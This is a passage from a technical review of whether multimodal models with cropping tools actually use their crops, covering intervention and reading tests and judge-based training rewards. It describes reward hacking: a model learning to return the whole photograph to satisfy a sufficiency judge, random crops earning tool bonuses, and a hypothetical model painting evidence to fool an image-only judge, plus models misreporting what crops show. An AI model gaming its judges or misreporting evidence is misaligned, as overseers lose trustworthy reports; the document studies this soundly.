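Pass rates on *VisualToolBench (VTB)* have risen since the first tests in 2025, when the best model passed 18.7 percent of tasks. Muse Spark 1.1 now leads Scale Labs' leaderboard with 44.8 percent, followed by GPT-5.4 with 29.2 percent. The leaderboard lists no GPT-6 models.

### Databases and web pages

In describing their method, Hou and colleagues write that their judge works with arbitrary tool outputs and needs only minimal changes for other tasks. But among the limitations, they write that it is "mainly tailored to image-centric operations, such as cropping" and provides no general measure for richer tools. They add that structured knowledge bases and changing web environments need their own definitions of faithful use.

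The second claim is more accurate, though even "image-centric" is too broad, because a judge without the original image can miss problems in a flip or a contrast change. The crop check works because a crop that shows the target usually contains the evidence. A database record, by contrast, can name the right customer but come from the wrong year, and a web page can discuss the right subject but be false. To check the record, a program could rerun the query on a saved copy of the database and compare the dates, but someone would still have to decide whether the query matched the question. To check the web page, the judge would need an independent source for the facts and a copy from the time of the run, since the live page may have changed.

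## Does a relevant crop show that the model used it?

A relevant crop shows only that the evidence was available. Researchers alter the crop in intervention tests to see whether the answer depended on it. In reading tests, they compare the crop with what the model writes about it to see whether the model read it correctly.

### From altered text to altered crops

Intervention tests on written reasoning began with text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues altered a model's chain of thought in several ways, such as adding a mistake, and checked whether the final answer changed. Jia and Mu's inserted errors and Zaman and Srivastava's three dots are later versions of the same idea.

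Liu and colleagues apply it to the text and the crops. To corrupt the text, they have GPT-4o rewrite the reasoning with exactly one mistake, which must point to one of the wrong options. To corrupt a crop, they shift and resize its box at random until it barely overlaps the original, and return that region instead. They also try replacing crops with noise and masking the target inside the crop. The table shows the change in accuracy on V*, in percentage points.

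| Model | Wrong text | Wrong region | Noise | Target masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.09 | −1.05 | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.20 | −1.64 | +0.55 | −1.09 |
| SCCM | −17.80 | −3.66 | −3.14 | −2.62 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner largely ignore their crops. DeepEyes lost 1.05 points, a net two questions out of 191. The reported p-value of 0.69 implies that four right answers became wrong and two wrong ones became right. For SCCM, the model trained to make sufficient crops, seven right answers became wrong and no wrong ones became right. That loss is unlikely to be chance, but it is small.

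The comparison between text and crops is uneven because the corrupted text supports a wrong answer, whereas the replacement crop usually just lacks the right one. In the harbour example, this is like telling the model that the flag is red in one test and showing it an empty quay in the other. A crop of a red flag would match the false text more closely. Some of the gap between 13 points and 1 point probably arises because a false statement misleads a model more than missing evidence does.

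The text also stays fixed while the crops change, and DeepEyes's text often contains the answer already. Zhao and colleagues had a judge read what each model wrote before its first crop came back. On 88.0 percent of V* questions, DeepEyes had stated or clearly implied an answer, and its final answer was the same in 95.2 percent of those cases. In one run, it wrote that a cart was green, chose the option "green", and then zoomed in. A different crop would probably not change such an answer. Pixel-Reasoner gave an early answer on only 21.8 percent of questions and CodeV on 8.2 percent, so their results need another explanation.

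DeepEyes still answered 76 percent of the questions correctly when its reasoning argued for a wrong option, so its answers don't simply follow its text either. It still had the crop and the whole photograph in that test, and it still had the text and the whole photograph when the crop changed. Because these sources overlap so much, corrupting one at a time can make all of them look unimportant.

### Does CodeV rely on its crops?

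Hou and colleagues ran a similar test on CodeV and looked at the reasoning and later tool calls as well as the answer. On V*, they masked every image the tool returned, replaced it with noise or a random crop from elsewhere, or removed it. The ranges below cover these four alterations.

| Share of runs that changed | DeepEyes | Pixel-Reasoner | CodeV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 3–6% | 17–40% | 79–90% |
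| Later tool calls | 0–1% | 3–18% | 24–51% |
| Final answer | 5–6% | 1–4% | 8–10% |

They conclude that CodeV "genuinely relies on tool outputs during inference". The evidence supports this well for the reasoning, in a limited sense: the crop clearly influences what CodeV writes next, while DeepEyes writes nearly the same text whatever the tool returns. But a change in wording counts whether or not the new text is accurate, so a model that described every crop wrongly, but differently each time, would score 100 percent.

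The evidence from the answers is much weaker. CodeV's answers change only two to four percentage points more often than DeepEyes's, or about four to eight questions on V*. Hou and colleagues explain that when the returned image is useless, CodeV often reasons from text alone or answers directly, and so reaches the same answer. This is sensible, but it also means about nine in ten answers did not need the crop.

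### The reading test

Zhao and colleagues published their reading test in November 2026. They run each model on V* three times, stop each run at its first tool call, and replace the returned crop. The replacement is either a crop centred on the target's human-drawn box or an image without the target (a random crop, a grey image or a black image). The model then continues, and a judge decides whether its next stretch of reasoning includes a claim that the target is visible.

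| Model | Denies a target that is there | Claims a target in a random crop | Claims a target in a black image | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 95.1% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 94.5% |

The last column covers target crops and random crops in roughly equal numbers, so a model that always reports the target as visible scores about 50 percent. DeepEyes almost always reports it as visible, while CodeV almost never does. Their scores are similar because each model gives nearly the same response to both kinds of crop.

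The rate of claims on target crops minus the rate on random crops measures how much a model's claims depend on what the crop contains. The difference is about zero for DeepEyes, 11 points for CodeV, 41 for Pixel-Reasoner and 89 for FaithTwI, which Zhao and colleagues trained. FaithTwI had an advantage because its warm-up examples taught it to state after each crop whether the target was visible.

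Position questions can't account for all of CodeV's denials. A crop centred on one object may leave out the other, which could excuse a denial, but only 76 of the 191 questions are about position. Even if CodeV denied the target on every one of them for that reason, it would still have denied about 80 percent of the targets on the other 115.

The labels in this test also come from a model, Qwen-Flash-Next, but its task is fairly easy because the researchers know what each replacement shows, so the judge only has to decide what the text claims. Four people checked a sample without knowing which model had written each response or what kind of image the model had received. On replaced images, the judge agreed with them 95.6 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.91. On the same responses, CodeV's denial rate was 84.5 percent by the human labels and 87.9 percent by the judge's. For FaithTwI,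 the rates were 12.1 and 19.0 percent. The judge seems to have labeled somewhat too many responses as denials, but not enough to affect the main result.

The judge was much less reliable on crops the models had chosen themselves, where its agreement with people about whether the crop showed the target had a kappa of only 0.44. These were also the only crops on which people disagreed with one another, and some contained just part of the target. The main results therefore use replaced crops, although the results on the models' own crops were similar. CodeV denied that the target was there in 84.1 percent of its crops that showed it, and DeepEyes claimed it was there in 94.1 percent of its crops that missed it.

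Harbour runs A and D pass the reading test, while A and B pass the crop check, so the choice of test affects which model looks best. Among the older models, CodeV looks most faithful on the crop check and Pixel-Reasoner on the reading test.

### Can both findings about CodeV be right?

CodeV's reasoning can depend on the crop and still misreport it. Given a crop of the green flag, CodeV may report a mast and some rigging but no flag. Given a crop of the quay instead, it may report a wall and no flag. Because the text changes with the crop, the intervention test counts the run as sensitive to the crop. The reading test, which measures whether the text is right about the target, would mark the first report as wrong.

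CodeV's retries can be interpreted in the same two ways. According to the human labels, it zoomed again after 76.2 percent of crops that showed the wrong region and 92.1 percent of grey or black images, whereas DeepEyes never did. Zhao and colleagues reject the interpretation that CodeV is checking its evidence, because it also reports that the target is missing and zooms again when the crop is good.

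Some evidence doesn't fit that account. In Hou and colleagues' runs, CodeV called its tool more than once on only 27 percent of V* questions. If it denied the target in most good crops there too, it must usually have answered without another look. Its later tool calls also changed in 44.5 percent of runs when random crops replaced the real ones, which suggests that it responded differently to good and bad crops. The two teams may have run the model differently. Zhao and colleagues also measured a lower accuracy for CodeV on V*, 80.6 percent compared with the published 84.8. The denial rate of 87.9 percent is reliable for their set-up but may be lower in others.

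Measurements of attention, the weights a model gives to earlier parts of its input as it writes, seem to give the reading test weak support. While writing its response to the first crop, CodeV gives that crop 1.1 percent of its attention, compared with 0.7 percent for DeepEyes, 6.0 for Pixel-Reasoner and 7.7 for FaithTwI. The support is weak because a crop with fewer tokens will tend to receive less total attention, and DeepEyes makes very small crops. Attention also doesn't show what the model took from the image.

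### How much does access to the tool add?

A simpler test is to remove the tool and compare accuracy. Zhao and colleagues did this with DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and CodeV on V* and HR-Bench. They report that the largest gain from tool access is 3.0 points, for CodeV on V*, and that access sometimes lowers accuracy, as it does by 1.1 points for Pixel-Reasoner on HR-Bench 8K. They write that all three models call tools on over 94 percent of questions, but their appendix gives only 41 to 76 percent for Pixel-Reasoner, so the tool's net effect on that model may be small partly because it often doesn't crop.

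Some other models gain more than these three, which are built on a 2025 base model. Wang and colleagues tested six models, including the newer Qwen3-VL and Mini-o3, a cropping model trained for long searches. They also ran each model with its tool returning random crops every time. The table gives accuracy on V*.

| Model | No tool | Tool | Tool with random crops | Runs that hit the call limit with random crops |
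|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

The tool improves Mini-o3's accuracy by 21.3 points on VisualProbe, a harder set of visual search questions, and FaithTwI gains 5.8 points on HR-Bench 8K. The gains from cropping are therefore not always small. They may be small on V* because every model in the table already answers at least 80 percent of the V* questions correctly without a tool, which leaves little room for improvement.

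The random-crop test measures both how much a model gains from a working tool and how it handles a broken one, so Mini-o3's 64-point fall is not the share of its answers that depend on crops. Its accuracy with random crops is below the 36 percent expected from guessing because many runs reached the call limit without giving an answer. Mini-o3 and the Qwen models often detected that the crop did not match their request and called the tool again, which returned another useless crop. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the limit, accuracy recovered only partly. Mini-o3 scores 82.3 percent with no tool, so repeated wrong crops lower its accuracy far more than having no crops does.

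Altered images are also unusual inputs, and the choice of alteration can affect the result. Pixel-Reasoner's responses described the target as visible in 57 percent of random crops but in 95 percent of black images, where its absence should be most obvious. Wang and colleagues use random crops for their main results because these resemble what the tool normally returns. But a random crop is still unusual after a request for a specific region, and a model that interprets it correctly may be reacting to the mismatch rather than to the missing evidence.

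An unchanged answer is just as ambiguous. DeepEyes's accuracy barely changes with random crops, but this alone doesn't show that it ignores them, because the whole photograph is enough to answer most of these questions. The reading test partly resolves this ambiguity. If a model claims to see the target when the crop is a black image, it didn't base that claim on the crop, whatever the photograph shows.

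### The effect of a single crop

Accuracy changes only when an answer crosses from right to wrong or back, so it misses smaller effects. Wang and colleagues therefore measure how each crop shifts the model's preference between the options. They pause the run, make the model answer at once, and take the probability of the right option minus that of the strongest wrong one. If this gap is $g_{\text{real}}$ after the real crop and $g_{\text{random}}$ after a random crop inserted at the same point, the contribution of the crop's content is

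$$\text{VEG} = g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{random}}$$

which they call the visual evidence gain. Since the tool request is the same in both cases, any effect of merely making it cancels out.

For DeepEyes on V*, the gap rises by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one, so an irrelevant crop produces nearly nine tenths of the rise. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rises are 0.200 and 0.001, so almost all of the rise comes from the crop's content. About 64 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls come when the gap already exceeds 0.95 and the crop can add little. In the remaining calls, the average gain from the content is large, at 0.55.

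Wang and colleagues attribute the rise after an irrelevant crop to the call itself. Forcing the model to answer early may also contribute, since a model trained to answer after a crop may give unreliable probabilities before one. DeepEyes had a gap above 0.95 before only 37 percent of its calls, although Zhao and colleagues found that it had usually written down its answer by then. Comparing real and random crops avoids this problem, since the model has made its call in both cases.

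Wang and colleagues also sort whole runs into groups. A run counts as "calibrated" if the model wasn't already sure of the right answer, at least one crop moved it towards that answer, and it stopped in time. On V*, this applies to 7.9 percent of DeepEyes's runs, 20.9 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 45.0 percent of Mini-o3's. They present as a central finding that these runs account for most of the accuracy that tools add. This follows partly from the definition, because the sorting uses the right answer to decide whether a crop helped. Runs in which tools improve accuracy are therefore likely to end up in this group, so its size is more informative than its share of the gains.

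### Separating help from harm

A small overall gain can hide many questions on which the tool mattered. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without a tool. With the tool, it gets six of the 20 failures right but gets five of the 80 successes wrong. Accuracy rises by one point although 11 results changed. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, write the difference in this form:

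$$\text{Acc}_{\text{tool}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no tool}} = \text{failures fixed} - \text{successes broken}$$

They then split each term by whether the model called the tool, because merely describing a tool in the prompt can change an answer. In the example, if two of the five broken answers came from runs without a crop, the crops could have caused at most three.

Ma and colleagues followed two models through training with a crop tool: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with it, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. They tested 21 checkpoints on six benchmarks, each time with and without the tool. Most of the improvement also appeared without the tool. The tool's own effect changed mainly because it less often made the models fail questions they could answer without it. The models made limited progress in using crops to answer questions they would otherwise get wrong.

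Zhao and colleagues found much the same when they repeated DeepEyes's training. Accuracy on V* without the tool rose from 71.9 to 83.3 percent, and accuracy with it ended only slightly higher, at 85.5 percent. Among crops that missed the target, the share where the model's output reported it as visible rose from 51.7 to 100 percent. They cite another 2026 study, *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, as also concluding that most gains come from the model's own ability.

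"Own ability" here means only what a model can do without the tool. Training with crops may have helped build that ability, but these results show that a higher score after such training is poor evidence that the finished model needs its crops.

The best questions for testing whether a model depends on its tool are those it fails without the tool. For run A, a researcher could first ask the model about the flag several times without letting it crop. If it nearly always answers "green", an unchanged answer after the crop is replaced reveals little. If it usually fails without the tool, succeeds with the real crop and fails again with a random one, the crop's content very probably made the difference. The researcher would have to force an answer after the random crop, so that a run that only reached its call limit didn't count as a failure.

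## What happens when a judge's verdict becomes a training reward?

A researcher who finds that a model crops the wrong parts of an image will want to train it to crop the right ones, and can use a model judge's score as the reward. The judge needs to be more reliable for training than for evaluation, because training shifts the model towards whatever raises the score, and a mistake by the judge can raise it as much as a good crop does.

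### Why not reward answers, or any tool call?

If only correct answers earn reward, the four harbour runs tie, so training can't teach the model where to crop. The model may even stop cropping. When Hou and colleagues trained CodeV's starting model on answers alone, it drifted towards reasoning in text without its tools.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, had met a similar reluctance to zoom early in training, and they added a bonus for using the tool:

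$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{acc}} > 0] \cdot R_{\text{tool}}$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ scores the answer, $R_{\text{format}}$ penalises badly structured output, and the bracketed term is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A run earns the bonus $R_{\text{tool}}$ if it contains at least one tool call and ends in a correct answer. The condition was supposed to encourage meaningful calls over arbitrary ones.

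On an easy question, though, a model can get most of the extra reward with a random crop. Suppose it answers correctly 90 percent of the time from the whole photograph and 95 percent of the time after a good crop, and a correct answer earns 1, plus a bonus of 0.2 if the model cropped. Its expected reward is 0.90 without a crop. A random crop that doesn't affect accuracy raises this to 0.90 × 1.2 = 1.08, and a good crop raises it to 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14. The random crop therefore earns three quarters of the gain from a good one.

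Liu and colleagues found that such a bonus can make a model's crops sufficient far less often. They trained the same starting model with several rewards and had GPT-4o check the crops on V*. With rewards for the answer and format only, the crops were sufficient in 28.8 percent of runs. With the reward used by Pixel-Reasoner's developers, which also encourages use of the image tool, the figure was 7.9 percent, although the model still cropped about once per question. The released Pixel-Reasoner reached 41.0 percent on the same check, so the bonus doesn't always lead to such a low figure.

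### Three rewards for useful crops

Hou and colleagues add an average score for the tool calls to the score for the answer:

$$R = \lambda_{\text{acc}}\, r_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_{\text{tool}} \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t$$

Here $n$ is the number of tool calls, $r_t$ is the judge's score for call $t$, and the two $\lambda$ are weights, with the smaller one applied to the tool score. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, takes the question and the returned image as input. It outputs 1 if the image clearly contains at least one object from the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match. Because the formula averages the scores, a model can't increase its reward just by cropping more often. But a useless crop still gets 0.25, while a run without any crop presumably gets nothing, so the model still receives a small bonus just for using the tool. For tasks that need no visual search,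 the tool score stays near zero unless the model makes an obvious error, such as requesting invalid coordinates.

*FaithEyes* uses the share of calls that both ran and helped:

$$r_{\text{tool}} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{fail}} + n_{\text{unhelpful}}}{n_{\text{tool}}}$$

$n_{\text{tool}}$ is the total number of calls, $n_{\text{fail}}$ is the number that crashed or returned nothing, and $n_{\text{unhelpful}}$ is the number that the judge found unhelpful. This score has a weight of 0.2, alongside an answer score of 0 or 1. A run also loses 0.2 for a malformed structure and another 0.2 if its answer doesn't follow from its reasoning. The judge that checks the images is the model under training, called with a different prompt, whereas CodeV's judge is static.

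Liu and colleagues reward crops for being sufficient and small:

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}} + \alpha \cdot r_s \cdot r_m, \qquad r_m = \frac{\bar{I}}{I}$$

The sufficiency score $r_s$ is 1 if Qwen2.5-VL-72B can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. $I$ is the number of image tokens in the run's crops, which grows with their size, and $\bar{I}$ is the average over all attempts at the same question. Liu and colleagues cap $r_m$ at 2 and set $\alpha$ to 0.5. A sufficient crop of average size adds 0.5 to the reward, and one of half that size adds 1.0, as much as a correct answer does.

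Because the formula multiplies $r_s$ and $r_m$, a small crop earns nothing unless it still shows enough to answer the question. If the formula added them, a tiny crop of empty quay could score 0 + 2, the same as a sufficient crop of average size at 1 + 1. The reward keeps favoring smaller crops, however, because each run is compared with the current average crop size, which falls as the model learns. Only the sufficiency check stops the crops from becoming too small.

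### The harbour runs as training examples

All four harbour runs correctly answer "green". Runs A and B crop the flag, and runs C and D crop an empty quay. The table assumes that a correct answer is worth 1, the tool weight is 0.2 except in the last row, the judge makes no mistakes, and all crops are the same size.

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
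| Answer, plus a bonus for any tool call | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| *FaithEyes* | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hou and colleagues | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last three rewards separate good crops from bad ones, as their designers intended. But they score B the same as A, although B reports no flag when one is plainly visible in its crop. They also score D the same as C, although D accurately reports an empty quay and C reports a flag that is not in its crop.

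This affects the text as well as the crop, because the training procedure applies a run's advantage to every token the model wrote in that run. B's false sentence therefore becomes more likely along with its good crop, and D's true sentence becomes less likely along with its bad one. Over many questions these effects may cancel out, since the reward does not depend on what the model writes after a crop. But the reward also does nothing to correct a model that misreads its crops. CodeV, which Hou and colleagues trained this way, fails the reading test because it denies that most of the targets it is shown are there.

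Under the *FaithEyes* formula, a run that misses the flag once and then finds it earns half the tool score of a run that finds it on the first try. Giving up after the miss earns zero, so the formula still rewards trying again. Once the model has a good crop, however, a second look can lower the score but not raise it, even when looking again would be sensible.

### When a small weight dominates

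A tool weight of 0.2 looks too small to compete with a correct answer. In the harbour group it is nevertheless the whole training signal. With the *FaithEyes* reward, the mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are

$$\frac{1.2 - 1.1}{0.1} = +1 \quad \text{for A and B}, \qquad \frac{1.0 - 1.1}{0.1} = -1 \quad \text{for C and D}$$

With a weight of 0.02, the rewards would be 1.02 and 1.00 and the standard deviation would be 0.01, so the advantages would still be +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight whenever all the answers in a group are equally good, including when they are all wrong.

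Such groups are common. If a model answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time, all 12 attempts in a *FaithEyes* group will be right 28 percent of the time, and all eight in a CodeV group 43 percent of the time. Both teams removed the easiest questions before training, but questions that were hard at the start become easy as the model improves.

The weight does matter in groups with both right and wrong answers. Suppose a group contains one run of each kind:

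| Run | Reward, weight 0.2 | Advantage | Reward, weight 0.8 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, good crop | 1.2 | +1.18 | 1.8 | +1.41 |
| Right answer, bad crop | 1.0 | +0.78 | 1.0 | +0.16 |
| Wrong answer, good crop | 0.2 | −0.78 | 0.8 | −0.16 |
| Wrong answer, bad crop | 0.0 | −1.18 | 0.0 | −1.41 |

When the judge's verdict on the crop has a weight of 0.2, correct answers get clearly positive advantages whatever the crop shows. At 0.8, a correct answer with a bad crop gets an advantage only slightly higher than that of a wrong answer with a good crop.

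*FaithEyes* tested weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Accuracy peaked at 0.2 and fell at higher weights, most sharply on mathematical reasoning, as expected from the table. The share of faithful runs rose with the weight but hardly changed beyond 0.2. The cancellation could be part of the reason, since a higher weight adds nothing in groups with uniform answers.

Hou and colleagues' printed formula subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With a weight of 0.2, their four harbour runs would get advantages of only +0.075 and −0.075, so the weight would keep the tool term small. Anyone copying a weight from one of these systems to another should therefore check how the training procedure scales rewards.

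### What the crop rewards changed

Both teams tested their rewards by removing or replacing parts and training again. Hou and colleagues report average accuracy on four perception benchmarks and six scores from reasoning benchmarks:

| Reward | Perception | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 67.5 | 51.2 |
| Answers, and whether they follow from the reasoning | 67.6 | 50.4 |
| Answers and crops, judged by GPT-5-nano | 68.7 | 52.4 |
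| Answers and crops, judged by Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.7 | 54.2 |

The crop reward raises the perception average by a modest 2.2 points with the Qwen judge. The gain on V* is four questions out of 191. The largest gain, 2.9 points, is on VLMBlinds, which isn't about finding small objects in large photographs.

The difference between the two judges is harder to interpret. Nearly all of the 1.8-point gap on reasoning comes from one benchmark, MathVision, where the model trained with GPT-5-nano scored 23.7 and the one trained with Qwen scored 33.6. *FaithEyes* suggests that visual tools can't help much with MathVision's dense numerical problems. If so, the gap is weak evidence of which judge is better at checking crops.

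These ablations also measure only accuracy. CodeV's crops pass the crop check more often than DeepEyes' crops do, but the two models differ in their warm-up examples, training questions and tools as well as their rewards. Without a faithfulness rate for the version trained on answers alone, we can't tell how much of CodeV's lead comes from the crop reward.

*FaithEyes* does report faithfulness for each variant. It uses the judge's verdict both as a reward and as feedback, which the model reads after each crop before it continues. The table shows the results without one or both of these uses. Faithfulness here is the share of correct runs with a crop in which a larger model finds at least one helpful image, counting images that the model would normally discard.

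| Training | Perception accuracy | Faithful: V* | Faithful: HR-Bench 4K | Faithful: HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and feedback | 79.4% | 86.7% | 76.2% | 53.1% |
| Reward only | 77.8% | 78.8% | 57.0% | 15.7% |
| Feedback only | 78.1% | 75.5% | 40.8% | 9.8% |
| Neither | 76.1% | 72.2% | 33.5% | 4.6% |

This is much better evidence that a reward can change where a model crops. Without the reward, the faithful share on HR-Bench 4K falls from 76.2 to 40.8 percent. The verdict's two uses, as feedback and as a reward, also strengthen each other. On HR-Bench 8K, feedback alone adds 5 points to the 4.6 percent baseline and the reward alone adds 11, but together they add 48. A plausible explanation is that feedback lets the model try again after a missed crop, and the reward trains it to do so.

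Removing the reward lowers perception accuracy by only 1.3 points, while the faithful share on HR-Bench 8K drops by more than 43 points. The model evidently answers most of these questions without good crops, so a crop reward can work as intended and barely raise a leaderboard score.

The judge's feedback can improve accuracy even without training. When *FaithEyes* gave DeepEyes and Thyme a large model's verdicts on their crops, accuracy on V* rose from 82.7 to 85.8 percent for Thyme and from 84.3 to 86.2 percent for DeepEyes. On HR-Bench 8K, however, DeepEyes fell from 70.4 to 68.1 percent.

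Feedback also complicates any later test of whether the model reads its crops. After a verdict that the red blanket is missing from a crop, the model can report this correctly without looking at the crop. In an analysis of attention on V*, the FaithEyes model attended more than twice as much to the verdicts as to the helpful crops when generating its answers. *FaithEyes* cautions that attention is only a correlate of reliance. To test whether this model reads its crops, researchers would have to withhold the verdict or supply a false one.

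### Should a wrong answer cancel the tool reward?

Zheng and colleagues give their bonus only for correct answers. *FaithEyes* applied the same condition to its own tool score, then abandoned it. The share of tool calls that failed to run spiked to about 18 percent, and the number of calls then dropped towards zero and never recovered. On a question the model can't yet answer, such a reward gives working code no advantage over broken code. When *FaithEyes* scored the calls independently of the answer, failures stayed low.

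The condition can't be the only cause, since DeepEyes was trained with it and still crops on almost every question. But DeepEyes only has to write four coordinates, while the FaithEyes model has to write a working Python program, which can fail in many more ways.

The study by Hou and colleagues is also the best evidence that simple program checks belong in the reward. They also penalise coding and cropping errors that a program can detect, but they don't report what happens without these penalties. They report that when they skipped the warm-up examples, the model either exploited the tool reward where it was easy to get or, once they introduced penalties, stopped writing code. Penalties seem to work only on a model that already knows how to use the tool.

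### The model that cropped everything

The clearest case of a model exploiting a judge's verdict comes from Liu and colleagues. When they trained their model without the size term, it learned to return the whole photograph, usually twice. On V*, its crops together covered an average of 199 percent of the original image, compared with 4.3 percent for SCCM, the version trained with both terms.

The judge was right that the whole photograph is sufficient, so a more accurate judge would have given the same reward. Liu and colleagues wanted small, informative crops but asked the judge only whether the crops were informative, and the model learned the easiest way to meet that criterion.

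A different judge did not expose the problem either. Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge during training and GPT-4o, with a longer prompt, for the evaluation. On HR-Bench 4K, GPT-4o rated the whole-image version sufficient in 58.6 percent of runs and SCCM in 51.4 percent. At 8K, the figures were 53.6 and 44.7 percent. The whole-image version also led on relevance at 4K, by 40.8 to 37.5 percent, although the reward did not measure relevance. SCCM was well ahead on V*, but largely because GPT-4o has trouble finding small objects in a full photograph, not because it detected the trick.

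Someone who looked only at the sufficiency scores on HR-Bench would have picked the whole-image version as the most faithful model. The trick was immediately clear from the size of the crops and the number of calls, both of which a program can compute. Liu and colleagues rightly say that this version is not comparable with the others.

CodeV's reward has no term for crop size. Hou and colleagues instead rely on warm-up examples with tight crops and on the judge, which they expect to reject images where the target is barely visible. That may well work for tiny targets. But under the printed prompt, the judge checks only whether the image clearly contains an object from the question, so a nearly complete photograph can pass when the target is larger.

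### Blind spots become targets

A judge's error rate before training is a poor predictor of its error rate afterwards, because training changes the outputs it judges. Suppose a judge can't tell which boat in an image is smallest. It passes 95 percent of crops that show the flag on the smallest boat, 90 percent of crops that show a larger boat, and 5 percent of crops that show empty quay. Crops of larger boats might be rare in a sample collected before training, so the judge would look reliable.

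Now suppose the model finds the smallest boat half the time and otherwise hits the quay. An honest search earns an average tool score of

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.50$$

while cropping the largest boat, which is easy to find, earns 0.90. If the model can read the green flag from the whole photograph anyway, its answers don't suffer. Training will then favour crops of the largest boat, and most of the judge's passes will be wrong, although neither its weights nor its prompt has changed. Researchers call this over-optimisation: the judge's score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls.

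Its signature is a gap that opens between the training judge and some independent measure. The published results contain a few hints of one.

On position questions, for example, GPT-4o judged the crops sufficient in 42 of SCCM's 76 runs, while people judged them sufficient in only 29. For DeepEyes, GPT-4o passed 13 runs and people passed 7. For Pixel-Reasoner, the counts were 25 and 22. The gap is largest for SCCM, the only one of the three models whose reward came from sufficiency verdicts, as over-optimisation would predict. But the numbers are small, and GPT-4o was not the training judge. GPT-4o also rated SCCM lower than people did on attribute questions and on the samples from HR-Bench.

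CodeV's lead over DeepEyes is much larger when measured by GPT-4o's verdicts than by human-drawn boxes. Part of the difference may come from successful second crops, which the box figures don't count. But the crop reward and GPT-4o's evaluation also use nearly the same criterion. The reward prompt gives full marks to an image that "clearly contains at least one object mentioned in the question", and the evaluation prompt passes one that clearly shows any such object. A model that had learned to crop whichever named object was easiest to find would do well on both and less well against the boxes.

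Using a different model for the evaluation protects against only some errors. If Qwen mistakes a buoy for a boat during training and GPT-4o doesn't, the evaluation will catch the crops of buoys that Qwen accepted. But it will miss crops of the wrong boat if both models accept them because neither sees the whole harbour. To catch those, the judge in the evaluation has to be given a different question or shown different images from the judge in training.

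*FaithEyes* does both with its separate evaluation prompt. But the two judges aren't fully independent, because the evaluation judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, also wrote the explanations used to train the model to judge crops.

The same overlap affects one of the ablations. When *FaithEyes* used Qwen3-VL-235B as the reward judge in place of the model itself, accuracy hardly changed, but the faithful share rose from 76.2 to 78.6 percent on HR-Bench 4K and from 53.1 to 56.2 percent on 8K. *FaithEyes* attributes the gain to the stronger judge, but the model may also have learned the preferences of the judge that later scored it. Either way, the difference is small, which is reassuring about the self-judging design. A model that judges its own crops might grow lenient, and the training procedure guards against this by never rewarding the words of the verdict directly. But the same weights produce both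 the crops and the verdicts, so some drift remains possible.

Liu and colleagues have the most convincing checks. SCCM still ranked first on V* with a second judge, reworded prompts and human labels. It also reached 61.3 percent on their relevance check, which measures something the reward did not, compared with 20.0 percent for the version rewarded only for answers and format. The crops therefore did improve, even if some over-optimisation took place.

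### Does it help to judge images instead of text?

In all three designs, the judge for the crop reward scores images and doesn't see the model's reasoning. Hou and colleagues argue that this judge then sees only material the model didn't generate. The general worry about showing the judge the reasoning is that rewarding text for sounding right may teach a model to write convincing text without changing how it reaches its answers.

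There is little direct evidence for judging images. In the CodeV ablation, a reward for answers that follow from the written reasoning changed perception accuracy by 0.1 points and lowered reasoning accuracy by 0.8 points, while the crop reward improved both. That comparison doesn't measure faithfulness. *FaithEyes* also kept a similar consistency penalty alongside its image reward.

Images are also a safe choice only if the tool can't add new content. Liu and colleagues' tool returns a region of the photograph, so every pixel the judge sees was in the original. CodeV and the FaithEyes model write Python, and a Python program can draw on an image, plot a chart or print a word on a blank background. To support the answer "green", a model could in principle paint a green flag. Neither team reports such behaviour, and a judge that sees only the question and the output would have difficulty detecting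 it. Comparing the output with the original photograph, or allowing only a fixed list of operations when the reward depends on the image, would solve this problem.

### Training on questions that need a crop

Zhao and colleagues avoid rewarding crops altogether. They suspect that models learn to ignore their crops because most training questions don't require them, and they change the questions instead of the reward. At each training step, they let the current model answer candidate questions without tools, once from the whole image and once with the correct crop supplied as well. They keep a question only if

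$$a_{\text{crop}} - a_{\text{whole}} \ge \delta$$

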